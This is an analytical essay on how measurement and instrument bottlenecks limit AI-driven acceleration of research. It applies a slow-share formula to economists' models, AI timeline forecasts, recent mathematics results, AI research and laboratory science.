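An AI agent that needs a new measurement has to wait until somebody takes it. Forecasts of automated research therefore depend on assumptions about how much of the work has to wait for measurements and how much that delays the rest. A short formula makes both assumptions explicit.

### How a slow share limits the total

Suppose a share e of research stays at its old speed while the rest runs k times faster. The overall speed, compared with the old one, is:

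Y = (e + (1 − e) k^r)^(1/r)

The exponent r describes how well fast work can make up for slow work. If r is 1, the two can replace each other, as when two teams produce separate results and we add them up. If r is −1, both are required, as when every project has to go through a fast stage and then a slow one. If r is near 0, the slow part still holds back the total but does not cap it.

With e = 0.3 and k = 10, overall speed rises 7.3-fold if r is 1, about 5-fold as r approaches 0, and 2.7-fold if r is −1. For example, when r is −1, a project that used to take ten months, including three spent waiting for measurements, now takes 3.7 months. The wait is still three months, but the other seven shrink to 0.7, and 10 / 3.7 is 2.7.

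| Slow share (e) | r = 1, k = 10 | r near 0, k = 10 | r = −1, k = 10 | r = −1, k unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

In the ten-month project, waiting now takes up 81% of the time. Making the fast part another ten times faster would raise overall speed only from 2.7 to 3.3 times the original, while halving the wait would raise it to 4.5 times. Once analysis is fast, quicker measurements help more than cleverer analysis, at least if r is close to −1.

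### Which share belongs in the formula

The e in the formula is a share of research effort, which counts of discoveries don't measure. Krauss's 13% to 19% and the radio astronomers' 65% are shares of successes. In the imaginary field of 100 projects, exploration accounts for 10% of the projects, 50% of the spending and 67% of the citations. Using these shares as e, with k = 10 and r = −1, would give speed-ups of 5.3, 1.8 and 1.4 respectively. Only the calculation from spending would be valid, and only if all the exploration were slow and all the hypothesis testing fast.

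Some exploration is fast, like the software search of Hubble's archive, and some hypothesis testing is slow, like the 15 years of work from identifying fluoxetine to getting it approved. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of research effort is held up by physical processes, whether or not the research tests a hypothesis.

Exploration can also be slow because it takes good judgement, as the failed shadow evaluations suggest. A better model could remove that delay, but it would not make cells grow faster.

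The speed-up also depends on whether effort is measured in money or in time. The formula above assumes that laboratories keep dividing their effort among tasks as before. The model in Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) lets a laboratory move money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still slow. With the same numbers and r = −1, his formula gives a 3.7-fold speed-up instead of 2.7, and the ceiling rises from 3.3 to about 11. These figures are realistic if money can buy more of the slow work, for example with a second telescope, but too optimistic if the work takes a fixed amount of time, as in a study that follows mice into old age.

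### Economists who expect bottlenecks

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the model to estimate how much AI could speed up research. In his main example, r is −1 and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, roughly the non-labour share in American and OECD figures. If AI made machines infinitely good at everything they now do, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. If AI could improve only half of those machine tasks, and the rest depended on things like telescopes, electricity and buildings, progress would speed up 1.44-fold.

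Automating people's tasks matters more. If infinitely good machines also did 90% of what human researchers do now, progress could be up to 225 times faster. But this assumes that the machines, including telescopes, all become infinitely good. If the equipment that makes up half of machine spending stays at its old speed, the same method gives a maximum speedup of about 18 times. That equipment accounted for only a sixth of the original budget, but its failure to improve would remove more than 90% of the possible gain.

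These results depend heavily on r. Jones takes his value from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found a negative exponent in every one, with a median of about −1. But that study looked at differences between the people on a team, so it is indirect evidence about how well an AI system could make up for a missing instrument.

In *AI in Research & Development*, an April talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) supported his view with examples from history. He argued that telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost infinitely, and that statistical software does in seconds what would take a person a lifetime. Yet he said astronomers still struggle with dark matter, and economics does not seem to advance ten times faster than before, though he admitted that it is hard to know how to measure this.

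The telescope example is weaker than the software example. Harwit's list has a burst of new phenomena soon after new techniques arrived, which looks like a large acceleration in at least one kind of discovery. Hard questions remain, such as what dark matter is, but astronomers could hardly have asked that one without the instruments.

Jones is more hopeful about automating ideas than about automating experiments. He notes that when researchers move far from their earlier work, the new work tends to be less influential, and that this penalty grew between the 1970s and the 2010s. A model trained on text from every field might avoid it. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. But somebody still has to make each material and test whether it is useful, and Jones expects experiments to be the bottleneck.

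Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers calculate quickly, but people still decide which hypothesis to test, and he argues that growth will accelerate sharply only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Princeton's Markus' Academy summarises a simulation by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI may bring explosive growth, but about 75 years later because of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that output in the same research is only 4% higher by 2040. These forecasts cover economic output, which also depends on services such as restaurants and construction, so science could speed up a great deal without contradicting them.

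### Forecasters who expect rapid progress

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI has a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution within a decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues later said that when they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

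Their group has since become more confident. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. Their main reason is that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

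This forecast is about AI research, where experiments are computations. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not necessarily speed up biology or astronomy as much as AI research.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted people to talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase Benjamin Jones quotes, and to ask which other factors become limiting when intelligence is very high. He named several, including the fixed speed at which cells and animals grow and the shortage of data in fields such as particle physics. He still thought that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

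His reason was that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and many of these are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He argued that the same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests skill, and that people could have made many of them years earlier. If so, much more intelligence would produce tools sooner, and the tools would speed up everything else. The low cost of many past prototypes fits this argument. But like other arguments from famous successes, it leaves out the equally clever people whose tools did not work.

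One number in Jones's model can represent the disagreement. If r is −1 and about half of human researchers' tasks cannot be automated, even millions of AI geniuses would not make progress ten times faster.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, partly because people and institutions adapt slowly and partly because AI has to learn many things from experience in the real world. Their more recent evidence comes from the shadow evaluations they carried out with others. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can improve a known score step by step, but cannot use the same method to choose which hypotheses to consider or to recognise that it should start again. The agents in that trial had all the equipment they needed,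 so this weakness, if it lasts, will slow automated research even in fields with no physical bottleneck.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no telescopes or samples, so their field shows what AI can do when almost no work has to wait for observations or experiments. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months of 2026. That rate is at least 16 times the previous record of four in a year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with internal Claude models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community around the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

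The largest single batch came from OpenAI, which published results on 372 problems in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 6% of all the problems it tried) and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper estimates very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than look for exceptions.

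This is excellent evidence that k can be large, but weaker evidence about exploration. An open problem is a stated question, and a conjecture is much like a hypothesis, because everyone knows in advance what a proof or a counterexample would settle. Mathematicians also explore, for example by working through many cases until they see a pattern worth conjecturing, but a count of famous problems cannot include a good question that nobody had asked before.

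The pace cannot continue for long on the same list. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months, and some of them are probably much harder. After that, progress will depend on people or machines finding new problems worth solving.

Mathematics may also have a slow share of a different kind. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some practical. If people have to understand each idea before anyone builds on it, their reading speed will limit progress just as a telescope's observing time does. Aaronson mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding and applying to AI as well.

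### AI research

AI researchers explore by training a model, changing something and seeing what happens, so computing power is their main instrument. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, while almost every stage of developing software takes place inside a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times.

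The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Whether this covers exploration in AI research depends on what counts as a test. A program's speed is easy to check, but nobody has a quick way to check whether an odd pattern inside a neural network deserves a month's work.

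Computing power is also limited, much like observing time at a telescope. If an effect appears only in very large models, researchers can't discover it by thinking about small ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this objection with the same kind of formula. If r is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress about 30 times faster without any increase in computing power.

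The ceiling of 30 comes from the formula with r = −0.2 and a weight of one half on computing power. With the same weight and r = −1, the ceiling would be only 2. Even with r = −0.2, overall speed would approach the ceiling slowly. Researchers who worked ten times faster would raise it 2.8-fold, and researchers who worked a thousand times faster would raise it about tenfold. Forethought quotes Epoch AI, which raised the objection, as saying that "there's no good estimate" of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other in AI research.

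The acceleration so far does not settle the matter. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast by the same group, Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI had made their coding about four times faster. If only coding had sped up, these two numbers would fit a slow share of 45% with r = −1 or 77% with r = 1. The employees may also have been too optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that coding was twice as fast, which would lower the 45% to 18%.

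*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that researchers test the question directly, and notes that experts disagree wildly about the answer. One useful experiment would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI help, then compare their progress. Varying the two separately would let researchers estimate both e and r.

The AI 2027 group already allows for some delays. In August it added the time needed to train a new model before an improved method takes effect, which made very rapid progress less likely in its simulations. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also set a six-month minimum in a quarter of his simulations for getting from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in case research has other steps that must happen in order. The model does not include AI that speeds up hardware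 research, which would make progress faster. Forethought separately examined whether shortages of training data might stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and was sceptical that they would.

The forecasters also assume that AI will acquire good judgement about research. The August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. The agents in the shadow evaluations, which ran on an older model, chose badly on tasks without checkable answers. These forecasts probably depend more on whether skill carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones than on any physical instrument.

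### Laboratory and observational science

Elsewhere in science, researchers wait for apparatus, samples and time. The computer scientist Hiroaki Kitano recognised this in *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), an optimistic proposal for automating science. He suggested that machines should generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, without first guessing which ones matter. Brute force had worked in chess after experts said it never would, and Kitano thought it might also work in science. He also listed three differences between chess and science: the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite, scientific knowledge is often vague or wrong, and testing a hypothesis usually requires an experiment, which takes time and money.

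In one of Kitano's examples, an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical by mistake and produced a thin film, which led to plastics that conduct electricity. Kitano describes the mistake as a random search beyond the usual range. A robot could try extreme concentrations on purpose and find such things more often, but it would also need a sensor that could register the film and a reason to pay attention to it.

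King is more optimistic in his recent survey. He thinks engineers have shown that they can automate each component of science, and that the remaining problem is to combine them. He says progress towards Kitano's goal of Nobel-quality discoveries by machines before 2050 is ahead of schedule.

The best evidence that computation can replace measurement is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists used to need X-ray diffraction or a similar technique to work out each shape, which often took months or years. King notes that AlphaFold's database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. For this task, fast work replaced slow work, so r was well above −1.

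However, AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had already measured. It can replace further measurements of much the same kind, but nobody could have trained it before X-ray diffraction existed. It also sped up only one step in drug discovery. In his 2026 talk, Benjamin Jones called AlphaFold a huge achievement but said it will not make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many experimental steps follow. Whether AlphaFold looks like a substitute for experiments can therefore depend on whether the goal is to know a protein's shape or to produce a medicine.

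An average e for all of science would be a poor forecast for any one field, because e differs so much between fields. It is probably close to zero in pure mathematics, unless people insist on understanding everything first. In AI research it depends on the supply of chips. It may be well over half in a field such as the study of ageing, where experiments take a long time and can't be sped up.

### Will instruments remain a bottleneck?

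The case for a lasting bottleneck is clearest when a discovery depends on a signal that no existing instrument can detect, as with gravitational waves before 2015. Harwit's record suggests that such discoveries are common in astronomy.

On the other hand, scientists have often had the evidence for a discovery and missed it, as physicists did with X-rays before Röntgen and astronomers did with the pulses of the Crab Nebula. Agents could search old data far more thoroughly than people can, and the anomalies in Hubble's archive show that plenty remains to be found. Most of these anomalies belonged to known types, though, which suggests that searching archives is better for finding more examples of known phenomena than for finding new ones.

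AI could therefore produce a burst of discoveries from existing data even if instruments are the bottleneck, but discoveries would slow as that data was exhausted. Similarly, in Benjamin Jones's model, ideas may become harder to find as a field advances, so the first gains from better AI can be larger than the later ones.

The bottleneck argument would therefore be seriously weakened if major unexpected discoveries came several times as often for a decade or more in fields with no new kinds of instrument and no increase in equipment funding. A few good years would not refute it. To test this, someone would have to choose the fields and define a major discovery now, before the results are known.

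### Will AI make instruments faster to build and run?

Opponents of this view accept that science needs instruments but expect AI to produce them faster. Software has already designed gravitational wave detectors that outperform human designs in simulation, though nobody has built one. AI can also reduce the number of slow experiments needed, as BATCHIE did with drug combinations, and robotic laboratories can run overnight.

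The time saved by faster design depends on how long the later stages take. Suppose an instrument takes ten years, two for design and eight for approval, construction and testing. Designing it ten times faster would save 1.8 years. To finish in about four years, the other stages would also have to take half as long, which would require faster factories and quicker decisions by funders. AI might help with both, but success in simulation is not evidence that it will.

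Small instruments are more promising for automated research. Many of the most productive tools began as cheap prototypes, so the hardest part was probably finding an idea that worked. An agent that could suggest and refine such ideas, and had a workshop to build and test them in, might shorten most of the process, though it would still have to deal with problems that no simulator includes.

Builders of new instruments could help test this argument by publishing when they proposed each one, finished the design, completed construction and took the first useful data. If design times for one kind of instrument fell from years to weeks over the next decade but the time from proposal to first data hardly changed, the argument would have failed for that kind. It would also fail as a claim about exploration if AI-designed instruments arrived quickly but found only what their designers had specified.

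Strong evidence in its favour would be a new type of instrument that AI had largely designed, that people or robots built much faster than usual, and that then revealed something nobody was looking for. Such evidence would probably come first from laboratory benches, because a cheap detector can go from idea to data within months, while a large observatory proposed today may not take its first data until well into the 2030s.
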